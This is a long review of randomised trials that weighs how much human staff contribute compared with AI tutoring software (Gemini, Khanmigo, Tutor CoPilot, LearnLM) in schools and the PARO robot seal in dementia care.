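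In the Sierra Leone trial, lessons with AI replaced ordinary ones, so extra study time cannot explain the result. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which Google ran with Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for disadvantaged learners. It involved 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half the classes to use Guided Learning, a setting in which the Gemini chatbot mostly asks questions and offers hints. These classes were to use it in two of their four weekly mathematics periods for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all.

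Each of these lessons had four steps:

1. The teacher introduced the objectives and checked what pupils already knew.
2. Pupils worked with Gemini in pairs. One typed while the other took notes and helped to think, and they swapped roles in the next lesson.
3. The class discussed what it had learned.
4. The teacher summed up the main points.

Before the lesson, the teacher set the objectives, wrote the prompts that pupils would type first, and drafted the beginnings of questions to put on the blackboard. During the second step, the teacher walked around helping pairs who were stuck.

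Classes with Gemini gained 0.258 SD more than the others, with a 95 percent interval of 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or larger than that of most human tutoring. According to attendance records, 69 percent of pupils in the Gemini classes reached 12 hours of Gemini lessons, and the average was about 15. These hours include the teacher's introduction and the class discussion, so the trial's measure of exposure also combines the system with its staff.

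All the teachers in the trial attended the same five- to six-hour course before the researchers randomly assigned classes to the two groups. The course covered the Gemini app, lesson preparation and ways of running the sessions. Better-trained teachers in the Gemini classes therefore cannot explain the difference. Many teachers also taught classes in both groups, which makes it less likely that the Gemini classes happened to have better teachers.

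The trial cannot separate the effect of Gemini from the effect of how teachers used it, even though both groups of teachers took the same course. Control teachers learned the four-step lesson but then went back to standard teaching, as the researchers had asked. Pupils in the Gemini classes got the chatbot, the paired work, the prepared questions and the novelty of a tablet or computer all at once. No group did the four-step lesson with a worksheet, or had Gemini on tablets without a lesson built around them. The gain might have come mostly from getting pupils to talk through problems in pairs, which a school could do without software.

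The package also included non-teaching staff. EducAid, a UK-registered charity that has long run free schools in Sierra Leone, stationed a monitor at each of the 12 schools throughout the trial. The monitors charged the devices, fixed technical faults and checked whether control classes were using Gemini. They generally stayed outside the classroom unless something broke. In focus groups after the trial, nine teachers mentioned internet or power failures, and one said the connection tended to stay down until the monitor stepped in. A ministry that copied the lessons without the monitors might get far fewer hours of use.

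Google's researchers write that the intervention was "not a technological fix" and that teachers' contributions were "as essential" as what Gemini offered. The focus groups make this plausible. Eleven teachers said that pupils had trouble reading or writing well enough to use Gemini, and one described pupils calling for help "from all angles". But the claim is still a judgement, because the trial never took the teachers away. Google has an interest in crediting Gemini, which makes its credit to teachers somewhat more credible, but it also has reason to reassure ministries and teachers that Gemini is not a replacement for staff. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026), Ghahramani presents the trial as evidence that AI can extend teachers' reach without replacing them. The trial is better evidence that AI can extend their reach than that it does not replace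 them, since it did not test replacement.

Teachers may also have passed on some of Gemini's benefit to pupils. Thirteen teachers described preparing lessons with it, and one reported learning from it that the zero in a number is called a "placeholder". If Gemini improved their explanations generally, pupils would gain even in lessons where nobody opened the app. Describing the package as just a system and a facilitator leaves out this effect, and a trial that counted only pupils' messages would miss it.

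The average also combines different results from the two grades. The estimated gain was about 0.35 SD in grade 8, but grade 7 pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than the control classes, by 0.078 SD. This is puzzling because teachers in both grades had the same training, lesson format and monitors. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so chance may have played a part. Still, a school cannot assume that the package will work wherever it provides the same staff.

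More trials of Guided Learning are coming. Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga registered one in August 2026, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, which looks at science scores in Indian junior schools. We would learn much more about what Gemini adds if such trials included even a small group that did the paired lessons on paper.

### Tennessee: staff and software in both groups

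The Tennessee trial comes closest to testing a change of software while keeping the staff. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight with a specialist or classroom teacher. Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned whole year groups either to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, or to continue as before. Attendance was 94 percent in both groups, so the Khan Academy practice replaced other remedial work rather than adding to it.

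The control groups carried on as before, which often meant using software too. In their control sessions, four of the 18 schools used only software, ten combined it with worksheets or small-group teaching, and four used no software. The trial cannot show what Khan Academy would achieve without the teacher. It also cannot isolate the effect of Khanmigo, because no group used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off.

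The programme raised scores by about 0.06 SD a year over two years. The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more. To judge whether Khanmigo contributed, Oreopoulos and Low compared the gain per hour of practice with estimates by Eames and colleagues (2026) for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Those estimates were 0.0047 SD per hour on average and 0.0086 SD in the classes that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. The Tennessee figure, 0.0072 SD, falls between the two.

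That similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 95 percent interval around the Tennessee figure runs from about zero to 0.015 SD per hour. Khanmigo could have doubled the gain from ordinary practice or added nothing to it. The records of what pupils did are stronger evidence. Although 96 percent of pupils sent Khanmigo at least one message, the median pupil wrote to it in only 17 percent of sessions with a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful. Of all the messages, 39 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Pupils consulted Khanmigo so little that it probably did not produce most of the gain.

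A teacher was in the room throughout and could follow pupils' progress on a dashboard and manage the sessions. Pupils practised for about half an hour a week, but they had to decide for themselves whether to ask Khanmigo, the AI tutor, for help. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default in January 2026, the share of exercise sessions with a message did not detectably change. An adult who gets pupils to do exercises may not get them to talk to an AI tutor, and a trial report that says only "teacher-supported" does not distinguish between the two.

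### Why the larger effect in Sierra Leone does not show that teachers made the difference

In the Sierra Leone trial, teachers built the lesson around the chatbot and told pupils what to type first, and scores rose by 0.258 SD in about two months. In the Tennessee trial, it was left to pupils to start using the tutor, and scores rose by 0.08 SD in the better of two years. The teachers' active role in Sierra Leone may explain the difference.

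It might, but the gap could also be chance. The two estimates differ by about 0.17 SD, and the standard error of that difference, combining those of the two trials, is about 0.12. A 95 percent interval for the difference therefore runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.41 SD, which includes zero.

Even if the gap is real, the trials differed in much more than the teachers' role. Gemini was the main activity in Sierra Leone's lessons, whereas Khanmigo was an aid to exercises that pupils could do without it. The Sierra Leone trial included whole classes, and the stronger pupils gained most, while the Tennessee trial enrolled only pupils who had fallen behind. The Tennessee control group also had small-group help and, in 14 of the 18 schools, at least some software. That is a much stronger alternative than an ordinary lesson in Sierra Leone, which is short of qualified teachers. Half of the test questions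 in Sierra Leone covered topics from the weeks of the trial, while the Tennessee trial used the district's regular screening test.

Both trials had an adult running the sessions, so comparing them can't show what happens without staff. At most, the comparison is between two ways of using a teacher, and the trials also differed in country, software, pupils and test. Random assignment made the groups similar only within each trial, not between Port Loko District and Hamilton County. A fair test of the idea would randomly assign some teachers in the Tennessee sessions to open with a prompt, have pupils work with Khanmigo in pairs and finish with a discussion.

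### What reporting guidelines ask about staff

Readers can only notice problems like these if researchers describe the staff. Medicine has checklists of what researchers should report. TIDieR (2014), for describing interventions, covers who delivered each part and their expertise, background and specific training. It also covers supporting activities, which would include charging tablets. CONSORT-AI (2020), an addition to the standard checklist for randomised trials, covers how the AI fitted into the trial setting, what the site had to provide, how much expertise users needed and how the output contributed to decisions. DECIDE-AI (2022), for early clinical studies of AI decision support, covers how the researchers familiarised users with the system. The main CONSORT checklist, revised in 2025, now includes who actually delivered the intervention and whether they did so as planned.

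How well trials comply with reporting standards depends on what is counted. Before TIDieR, Hoffmann, Erueti and Glasziou (2013), in *Poor description of non-pharmacological interventions*, found that trial reports adequately described only 39 percent of 137 non-drug treatments. Martindale and colleagues (2024) checked 65 trials of medical AI against CONSORT-AI and found that the median trial met 90 percent of the items. That is encouraging, but a trial can meet every item and still leave the staff's effect unknown, because the checklists require a description of the staff but not a comparison group without them.

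CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI are for health research, so classroom trials need not follow either, but the Sierra Leone report is fairly thorough by their standards. It gives the length and content of the training and the number and duties of the monitors, and Google has released the training guide for others to use. It does not give the cost of the monitors or the training, whereas De Simone and colleagues report that the six-week pilot in Nigeria cost about $48 per pupil.

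The Tennessee figure of about $15 per pupil a year covers only the software licence, on the grounds that the district was already paying for the remedial sessions. It also excludes the training, coaching and project management in the trial's registered plan. Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that other districts adopting the programme may not have the support their research partnership supplied.

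## Classroom trials that change only the staff or only the software

Some classroom trials give every school the same software and vary only the staff, while others keep the tutors and vary only the software. Few follow either design perfectly, but several come close.

### The same website with and without an assistant

The Uttar Pradesh trial is one of the most direct tests of what an assistant adds. The researchers first excluded seven schools that reported too little digital equipment to take part. They grouped the remaining 83 by location and chose one or two from each group by lottery, 28 in all. They offered these schools an assistant, known as a lab-in-charge, for 31 weeks from August 2024 to February 2025. The assistants were part-time contractors who worked two to four days a week.

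Oreopoulos and colleagues report results for two samples, because they had doubts about some schools' scores on the first test.

| | Fuller sample | Smaller sample |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 80 | 74 |
| Pupils with results | 7,888 | 5,535 |
| Weekly practice with an assistant | 39.6 minutes | 47.4 minutes |
| Weekly practice without one | 7.1 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| Gain in mathematics | 0.326 SD | 0.440 SD |
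| Registered pupils missing from the results, with and without an assistant | 42% and 46% | 55% and 60% |

Both samples omit three control schools that could not hold the final test. The smaller one also omits six schools where pupils seem to have cheated on the first test, which is sensible because researchers cannot adjust for starting scores they don't trust. But four of those six schools were due to get an assistant, and all four were among the five where the programme broke down for lack of devices, internet access or support. Omitting them removes most of the failures from the assistants' side of the comparison. A department that offered assistants to all its schools would have failures too, so the larger sample's 0.326 SD is the better guide to what it would get. The widely quoted rise from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes comes from the smaller sample. In both samples, the gain is roughly 0.1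 SD for every ten extra minutes a week.

The missing pupils are a bigger worry. More than four in ten registered pupils in the fuller sample did not take the final test, probably because many had left the boarding schools. Schools with an assistant tested a slightly larger share of their pupils, which would inflate the gain if the extra pupils were strong ones. In a rough worst case, where the extra pupils were all top scorers, evening up the two groups would mean removing the top 8 percent of scores from the schools with an assistant. If scores follow a bell curve, the gain would then fall from 0.326 to about 0.16 SD. It would rise by a similar amount if the extra pupils were all at the bottom. So the missing pupils could account for a good part of the result, but probably not all of it.

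The trial cannot separate the effects of the assistants' many duties, which also included teaching pupils to use the tablets, stopping them from drifting off to games and encouraging practice over the winter break. However, 15 of the 37 extra minutes of weekly mathematics practice took place outside school hours. Protected time in the timetable cannot directly explain those 15 minutes, so the prize campaigns, or habits formed in the sessions, probably contributed.

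According to J-PAL, pupils with an assistant also mastered about one more skill per hour of practice than pupils in the control schools, who mastered about two. Oreopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign of better practice. It may be, but some of the exercises the assistants chose were catch-up work, which pupils might master faster simply because it is easier.

The control schools kept Khan Academy and got initial training and encouragement. Unlike the year before, though, nobody actively promoted the platform there during the trial, and some of the earlier support lapsed. The measured "staff effect" therefore combines the effect of the assistants' work with the effect of active promotion. The effect of promotion is probably small, because use was already low in the year of full promotion.

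The assistants' pay and training made up 61 percent of the budget, managing the programme 22 percent, and monitoring and the campaigns 17 percent. Giving the assistants' duties to existing teachers would therefore save at most about $8.50 of the $14 per pupil.

Oreopoulos and colleagues think such a handover could work. They write that the assistants "were not the necessary variable" and that the gains came from the structure around the software: a person answerable for its use, protected time, quick repairs and a check on whether pupils were working. A reassigned teacher or a trained member of the community might provide this. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because every school that had the structure got it through an outside assistant. If a department dropped the assistants and gave teachers the job without freeing any of their time, use of the software could easily fall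 back to the low level of the year before.

The paper also concludes that technology and content are not the central constraint on this kind of learning. The trial is weak evidence for that, because all the schools had the same technology and a better program might have helped as well. The trial also does not measure what the software added, because no school had an assistant without Khan Academy.

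### Coaching teachers instead

Unlike an assistant, whom a school has to pay every year, a coach is meant to help teachers only until they can run the software on their own. Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues, in *Teaching Teachers To Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively*, tested such coaching with Khan Academy in Arlington, Texas. They randomly assigned 224 mathematics teachers, in groups by school and grade, to get a coach in 2021–22 or to wait until the following year. The 33 coaches, mostly university students, met each teacher online for about half an hour a week to set goals, go through progress data and pick out pupils who needed help. Later, they often switched to email.

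The paper's summary gives gains of 0.12 to 0.22 SD, but these figures come from two quite different experiments. Across all 10,979 pupils in Arlington, coaching had no statistically significant effect, with estimates from 0.025 to 0.044 SD. In grades 3 to 6 the gain was 0.17 SD, or 0.12 SD after adjusting for pupils' characteristics. In grades 7 and 8 the estimates were negative but very imprecise. The younger classes practised for about 35 minutes a week and the older ones for about 8. Timetables may partly explain this difference, as the younger pupils had 70 minutes of mathematics a day and the older ones 50. The researchers separated the age groups partly because their practice times had turned out so different, so the result for the younger pupils needs to be replicated.

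The 0.22 SD figure comes from a one-week revision exercise in Nashville that did not test coaching. All the pupils used Khan Academy, and a lottery decided which of two topics each pupil practised. The 1,130 pupils who took both tests did better on the topic they had practised. This is good evidence that a week's practice helps with a topic, but we can learn little from it about whether a coach can keep pupils practising for a year.

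Even the Arlington trial did not isolate the effect of staffing. Khan Academy is free, so the control teachers could have used it, but hardly any of their pupils did, and the trial in effect compared coached use with no use. That may still be the right comparison for a school thinking about cutting support, because the software would remain available after the cut but people might stop using it.

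Coaching depends heavily on the teacher. One teacher whose class practised little said it was "hard for me right now to get them to do it", because the teacher didn't much want to do it either. Another, whose class practised a lot, put this down to "an expectation that it gets done". Pupils in classes that averaged at least 35 minutes of practice a week did better than pupils with similar earlier scores in other classes. But J-PAL's *The Impact of Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning* notes that the researchers did not randomly vary practice time. Teachers who get their classes to practise may be better teachers in other ways.

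The coaching study by Oreopoulos and colleagues describes coaching as a one-off cost, on the grounds that coached teachers can carry on by themselves. If this is right, coaching is a much safer investment than an assistant whose post may be cut. But the reported results cover only the year in which the coaches were working.

Bypassing teachers may be worse than leaving them uncoached. In Pakistan, *Engaging Teachers with Technology Increased Achievement, Bypassing Teachers Did Not* (Beg, Halim and colleagues, 2022) found that video lessons helped only when teachers were engaged in using them. The coaching study cites this paper for the point that pupils are not generally motivated to work through exercises alone. But presenting a lesson through a teacher and giving it directly to pupils are different ways of using the material, so the contrast involves more than staffing.

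An experiment in El Salvador by Büchel and colleagues (2022) varied both the adult and the software. Some primary pupils got extra mathematics lessons from a teacher without software, some from a teacher with Khan Academy, and some used Khan Academy supervised by a technical assistant. A control group got no extra lessons. Pupils in all three kinds of lesson scored higher than the control group, and those who used Khan Academy scored about 0.08 SD higher than those who had only a teacher. A school might conclude that it can run such sessions without a qualified teacher, but the experiment did not test whether pupils could use Khan Academy without an adult supervising.

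Singh, Navarro-Sola and Oreopoulos (2025), in *Education Technology*, claim that results depend much more on how schools use a tool than on which tool they buy. The Uttar Pradesh trial fits this claim, but it varied only the support. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary both the support and the quality of the software in the same set of schools.

### Adding human tutors to practice software

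Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have repeatedly compared software alone with what they call human-AI tutoring. In human-AI tutoring, pupils practise on adaptive software while a human tutor monitors several of them, often over a video link. The "AI" is mostly exercise software that estimates what a pupil knows, rather than a language model.

*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported on 635 pupils at one American middle school. In the autumn the pupils used IXL, a commercial mathematics program, without tutors. In the spring, university students joined them on Zoom twice a week, for sessions with about 30 minutes of practice. Pupils who had scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test got a tutor who started conversations without being asked and spent about 7.5 minutes with each of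 about four pupils. For the stronger pupils, a tutor with a group of about ten waited for questions and spent one to three minutes with each pupil.

The researchers put most weight on the 287 pupils closest to the median, who were the most alike. Once the tutors arrived, these pupils practised 25 percent longer and became proficient in 36 percent more skills. Their scores on a national test had grown at about 1.3 times the national norm in the autumn, and in the spring that growth rate increased by 61 percent of the norm. In the full sample the increase was 26 percent of the norm, which could be due to chance.

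The software and the pupils stayed the same between autumn and spring, but the time of year changed. The national norms allow for ordinary differences between terms, but not for anything peculiar to this school that spring. No group carried on with IXL alone, so any such change would look like an effect of the tutors. The winter test also ended the autumn period and began the spring one, so if pupils did unusually badly on it, autumn growth would look too low and spring growth too high. The average gains differ enough between grades to make this a real concern. Between winter and spring, fifth-graders gained 13 points and sixth-graders gained 3, against a norm of 4 for both grades.

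An earlier study by the same group matched pupils who had tutors with similar pupils who had only the software, and compared them over the same full year. Gurung and colleagues report that the tutored pupils progressed 0.36 of a grade level further within the software but did no better overall on the state test. Weaker pupils did benefit, and those one standard deviation below the average gained 0.15 standard deviations. Matching gives weaker evidence than random assignment, but the result suggests that a school short of tutors should keep them for its weaker pupils.

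The 2026 results support the same conclusion. The stronger pupils, who got very little of a tutor's time, showed no clear improvement in test growth, even though their practice time rose about as much as the weaker pupils' did. Perhaps a scheduled session with an adult present is enough to get pupils practising, while conversation with the tutor matters more for what weaker pupils learn from the practice. If so, a school that replaced its tutors with a supervisor might still see high usage but lose some of the benefit.

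Schools can also use software to spread a tutor's time across more pupils. Gurung and colleagues describe a year-long randomised trial by Bhatt and colleagues in which each tutor had four pupils. The tutor taught two while the other two used software, and the pairs swapped on alternate days. This cost 30 percent less than continuous tutoring and raised state test scores by 0.23 SD, close to the 0.26 SD found in a separate trial of continuous tutoring. The result is encouraging for a school that wants to halve tutoring time rather than end it. But the two gains come from different trials, each with its own control group, and neither trial tested the software alone.

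### A new tool for the same tutors

Other trials keep the tutors and change only the software, which measures how much AI adds when a person is already teaching. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial, run with FEV Tutor, a company whose staff taught mathematics by online chat. The trial involved 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 at nine schools in the southern United States. A lottery gave 388 of the tutors the AI tool. The trial lasted about seven weeks in spring 2024.

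Tutor CoPilot is a button in the tutor's chat window. When the tutor presses it, the program replaces names with placeholders and sends the lesson topic and up to ten of the latest messages to OpenAI's GPT-4. It then offers several replies based on strategies such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. The tutor can edit a reply, ask for another or ignore them all, and pupils never see the tool.

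Lessons ended with a short quiz called an exit ticket. Pupils passed it in 66 percent of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62 percent of sessions with tutors who didn't. Tutors with the tool were also more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking and less likely to offer generic praise. These tutors had some extra training in using the tool, but Wang and colleagues expect that this made little difference because all the tutors had already learned similar teaching methods.

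The effect is more impressive because tutors used the tool in only about 29 percent of the sessions where they had it. If it made no difference in the other sessions, the gain where they did use it would be about 14 percentage points (4 divided by 0.29). The tutors were the users in this trial, and nobody reminded them to use the tool. A company wanting the larger effect might have to employ someone to encourage its tutors, much as the Uttar Pradesh programme did for pupils.

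The tool seemed to help weaker tutors most, but the evidence for a difference between tutors is weak. Among the lowest-rated third, the pass rate was 65 percent with the tool and 56 percent without it, which brought them level with better-rated tutors who lacked it. In the researchers' model, the effect for the lowest-rated third was about 6 percentage points larger than for the highest-rated third, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −1 to 13. The trial was too small to measure this difference well, so it gives a provider little basis for hiring cheaper, less experienced tutors and relying on the software.

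We also don't know whether pupils kept what they learned. Wang and colleagues found no effect on end-of-year test scores, but the trial was poorly suited to finding one, because the platform kept matching pupils with different tutors, and many pupils had sessions both with tutors who had the tool and with tutors who didn't. They project a gain of 0.024 SD from a full year of tutoring with the tool. At 30 sessions a year, four extra passes per hundred sessions would mean 1.2 more exit tickets passed, and in earlier data each additional pass was associated with a test score 0.02 SD higher. The projection assumes that passing a ticket reflects learning that raises the later score, but the association may partly exist because more able pupils pass more tickets. Checking the projection would take a trial of about 16,000 pupils.

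The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year for the use of GPT-4, not counting the tutors' salaries. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* reports that FEV Tutor built the tool into all its sessions after the trial, but that the company was no longer active by January 2025. A school that has lost its tutors gets no benefit from such a tool, even at that price.

### What the LearnLM approval rate can and cannot tell a school

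LearnLM took over more of the tutor's work, since it drafted the messages and the tutor decided whether to send them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 and 17 tutors, all qualified teachers. The trial randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a pre-written hint whenever they got the first question in a unit wrong, and the other 74 to get a chat instead. Each chat was also randomly assigned to either a tutor writing alone or a tutor supervising LearnLM. The pupil's screen looked the same either way.

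| Pupil's success after the help | Hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

A tutor was present in both kinds of chat, so the difference between the last two columns shows what LearnLM added to a tutor's work. The difference was sizeable only for the next unit, at 5.5 percentage points (95 percent credible interval −1.4 to 12.4). The researchers estimated a 93.6 percent probability that supervised LearnLM was better on this measure. The true advantage may be larger, because some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM and may have used them when working alone.

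The tutors passed 76.4 percent of LearnLM's drafts almost unchanged, but this does not show that LearnLM could do about three-quarters of the job alone, or that pupils would lose at most a quarter of the benefit if the tutors left.

One reason is that a single bad message can spoil a pupil's whole conversation. If a conversation contains six drafts, and each independently has a 76.4 percent chance of approval, the chance that the tutor would leave all six unchanged is 0.764⁶, or about 20 percent. The edits probably cluster in difficult conversations, so more than 20 percent of conversations would need no edits, but the rest would need more help than the average suggests.

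The drafts also came from conversations that a tutor was already steering. When a tutor cut short a string of questions, LearnLM wrote its next draft for a pupil who was still taking part. Without the tutor, that pupil might already have become annoyed or left. The approval rate could therefore be lower in conversations that no tutor had corrected.

Approval is also a tutor's judgement and does not measure learning. A busy tutor may approve a mediocre draft because other pupils are waiting, or rewrite a good one as a matter of taste. If the edits kept some pupils from giving up, much of the tutors' value would come from a small share of the messages.

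To find out, researchers would need to send some of LearnLM's drafts to pupils unreviewed. They could start with a random share of conversations, with a tutor watching who could step in. Such a trial is easier to justify because the tutors found no harmful drafts.

A school may be more likely to give each tutor more pupils than to remove tutors altogether. After the trial, the researchers ran an informal simulation in which tutors supported by LearnLM kept up more conversations at once. But a tutor with ten conversations open has less time to notice that one pupil is losing patience. Busier tutors might well approve a higher share of the drafts because they read them less carefully, and a manager who relied on the approval rate could conclude that the school needed even fewer tutors.

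## Care technology with and without a human guide

In nearly all the classroom trials, an adult was in the room with the pupils. Researchers in Australian care homes provided less guidance. They gave people with dementia a robot and left them to do what they liked with it.

### A robot seal with nobody leading the session

PARO is a robot that looks like a baby harp seal and weighs about as much as a newborn child. Its sensors detect touch, light, sound and temperature, and its software chooses a reaction, such as moving a flipper, turning its head, blinking or crying like a pup. It can also recognise voices and respond to repeated words, as Shoesmith, Clarke and colleagues (2024) explain in *Using PARO, a robotic seal, to support people living with dementia*. PARO counts as AI under the OECD's broad definition, but it can't hold a conversation or suggest something to do. If a resident ignores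 it, a person has to draw them in, so one might expect a facilitator to matter a great deal.

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, tested the robotic seal PARO with 415 residents of 28 care homes in south-east Queensland. They randomly assigned nine homes to PARO, ten to the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and nine to usual care. Residents in the first two groups were scheduled for 15-minute sessions three times a week for ten weeks. A research assistant brought the seal, gave a short scripted introduction, left, and came back to collect it. Moyle and colleagues chose this format because, by their account, all the earlier PARO studies had used a person to encourage interaction, which made it hard to know whether the person or the robot had produced the benefit.

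Assistants filmed the residents, and coders timed what each resident did before and during a session. The table shows the differences between groups after ten weeks, with 95 percent intervals. A positive difference means the first-named group had the better result.

| Outcome | PARO against toy | PARO against usual care | Toy against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 13.1 (9.1 to 17.1) | No seal to look at | No seal to look at |
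| Positive talk with or about the seal | 3.6 (0.8 to 6.4) | No seal to talk to | No seal to talk to |
| Showing pleasure | 0.8 (−0.2 to 1.7) | 1.1 (0.3 to 1.9) | 0.3 (−0.5 to 1.1) |
| Less time with a neutral expression | −0.5 (−2.9 to 1.9) | 3.1 (0.5 to 5.7) | 3.6 (1.3 to 5.9) |
| Less agitation on video | 1.3 (−1.7 to 4.2) | 3.3 (0.9 to 5.8) | 2.1 (−0.5 to 4.6) |
| Less agitation in staff ratings | 1.0 (−3.8 to 5.8) | 1.9 (−2.0 to 5.8) | 0.9 (−4.1 to 5.9) |

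The first column approximates the system's effect without staff. The working robot clearly held residents' attention better than the toy, by 0.61 SD for looking and 0.29 SD for talking. It did not clearly do more for their mood or agitation. On the central estimates, the toy achieved about 60 percent of PARO's reduction in agitation observed on video, but the intervals are wide enough that the robot's electronics could have contributed most of that reduction or none of it.

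PARO's advantages over usual care were small, at 0.20 SD for pleasure and 0.12 SD for agitation. Staff ratings showed no significant difference between the groups, but they are a poor check because many care workers did not fill in the forms. Novelty also played a part, as PARO's advantage over the toy on pleasure was 0.59 SD in the first week but no longer significant by the tenth. Five weeks after the sessions ended, there was little sign of lasting benefit.

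Anger was also higher with PARO than with usual care in the first and fifth weeks, though only a few residents became angrier. When the researchers reviewed the videos, they found that residents were annoyed that the seal had interrupted what they were doing, that other residents kept handling it, or that somebody had taken it away. They were rarely angry with the seal itself. A good session leader might have prevented some of this anger by picking a better moment or ending the session more gently.

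Nobody led the sessions, but they still took staff time. The 138 residents in the PARO group had 25.8 sessions each on average, so someone had to fetch, introduce and collect the robot more than 3,500 times. The trial removed the work of motivating residents but still relied on someone to get the robot used, so it can't show what would happen in a home that bought a PARO and made nobody responsible for it. Residents also weren't always completely alone with the robot, because the assistants filmed some sessions with a hand-held camera.

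Moyle and colleagues conclude that care homes should use PARO to comfort residents while staff are busy elsewhere, not to replace staff time. They add that a soft toy may be enough where money is short, which follows fairly directly from the results. Their advice against replacing staff time is a judgement, because no group in the trial got extra staff time instead of a robot. Still, the robot's effects were small, so a manager has little reason to risk the replacement.

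PARO costs about £5,000, and *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* (Bradwell, 2022) tested cheaper robot cats and dogs sold as Joy for All. Four care homes in Cornwall each got one cat and one dog, and staff decided how to use them. After four months, symptoms such as anxiety, depression and apathy had fallen in these homes and risen slightly in four homes without robots. This is encouraging for homes that can't pay for a session leader. But care workers who chose when to offer a pet, and to whom, were doing part of a facilitator's job, and the trial did not measure how much of it they did. Care staff also rated the symptoms knowing whether their home had robots, and 20 of the 83 residents died before the follow-up.

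Bradwell describes a hospital trial in which Wexler and colleagues compared robot pets with human visitors. Eighty older patients got a Joy for All pet for their whole stay, and another 80 got 15-minute visits from a nursing student. The patients with pets had less delirium, less loneliness and fewer falls. But they had the pets for far longer than the other patients had the student, so the trial doesn't show that a robot is a better visitor than a person. No group had both, so we can't tell whether a visitor would have made the pet more useful.

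### Staff-led sessions with the same robot

The other PARO trials mostly tested the robot and a session leader together. *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (2013) reports on 40 residents of a care facility in Auckland. Some spent an hour with PARO twice a week for 12 weeks, and the rest attended the facility's normal activities. Loneliness fell in the PARO group compared with the others. But the sessions had no main effect on quality of life, according to *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many trials).

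Jøranson and colleagues (2015) found that agitation and depression fell among nursing home residents after 12 weeks of twice-weekly PARO sessions. The scoping review *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people with dementia and family carers* reports that trained nurses led these group sessions and that residents with severe dementia also used less psychiatric medication.

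A second Auckland trial is more revealing because the same people used PARO with and without a session leader. Liang, Piroth and colleagues (2017), in *A Pilot Randomized Trial of a Companion Robot for People With Dementia*, recruited 30 pairs, each a person with dementia and the relative or friend who cared for them. Half the pairs got PARO for six weeks. At a day centre, researchers ran half-hour sessions two or three times a week for groups of three to six. They introduced the robot, showed people how to stroke its flippers, and passed it round. Each of these pairs also had a PARO at home, with a three-page manual.

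At the day centre, people in the PARO group smiled or looked happy in 82 percent of observations, compared with 57 percent for people doing the centre's usual activities. They also talked to staff in 47 percent of observations, compared with 26 percent. At home, PARO had no significant benefit for agitation, other symptoms of dementia, medication or stress hormones.

The session leaders may not explain the difference, because the two settings used different measures. The day-centre figures describe people's behaviour while they sat with the robot. The home figures came mainly from carers' reports of symptoms over several weeks, which are much harder to change, and a brief smile during a session could easily go unrecorded in them. The extra talk with staff may also have come partly from sitting in a small group with an attentive researcher, which the comparison group did not have. With only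 24 people in the main analysis, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit at home.

The carers' own accounts are more direct evidence. Many felt they had to supervise and be there to get the person interested in the robot, so PARO gave them another task rather than a rest. But one carer handed PARO over in the morning while she got ready for work, and the person she cared for, who was often anxious at that hour, no longer became distressed at being left alone. The need for a guide may therefore vary a good deal from person to person.

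Subtracting the benefits in the Queensland trial from those in the staff-led trials would be weak evidence of how much the facilitator contributed, because the trials differed in many other ways. The Queensland sessions lasted 15 minutes and were for one person at a time, while the staff-led ones were mostly longer and for groups. The first Auckland trial measured loneliness, but the Queensland trial did not.

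Differences in the severity of people's dementia could produce a gap by themselves. In the second Auckland trial, the people who consistently responded well to PARO averaged 43 out of 100 on a cognitive test, and the others averaged 13. In a ten-week PARO programme described in the scoping review, people with milder impairment and less agitation also gained more. Residents in the Queensland trial averaged only about 7 out of 30 on a different test. A trial with less impaired residents might find a larger benefit regardless of who ran the sessions.

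Comparing two groups that both have a leader avoids some of these problems. Before the Queensland trial, Moyle and other colleagues ran a pilot that compared PARO sessions with a reading group, which also needs someone to run it. The meta-analysis lists gains in quality of life and pleasure with PARO, along with more wandering. But each group had only nine people, so the pilot provides little evidence about how much PARO adds when staff are present.

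### Is a skilled facilitator necessary?

Some clinicians believe that the PARO robot needs a skilled facilitator. Shoesmith and colleagues studied a hospital ward for people with dementia in the north of England, where psychology staff offered PARO to one patient at a time. A staff member introduced the robot, encouraged the patient to talk to it or stroke it, then had the patient say goodbye and promised that they would meet again. The researchers interviewed six health workers, four patients and three relatives, and watched six sessions. They concluded that for PARO to help, a skilled facilitator should deliver it one to one when the patient needs it, in sessions that have a structure but follow the patient's lead.

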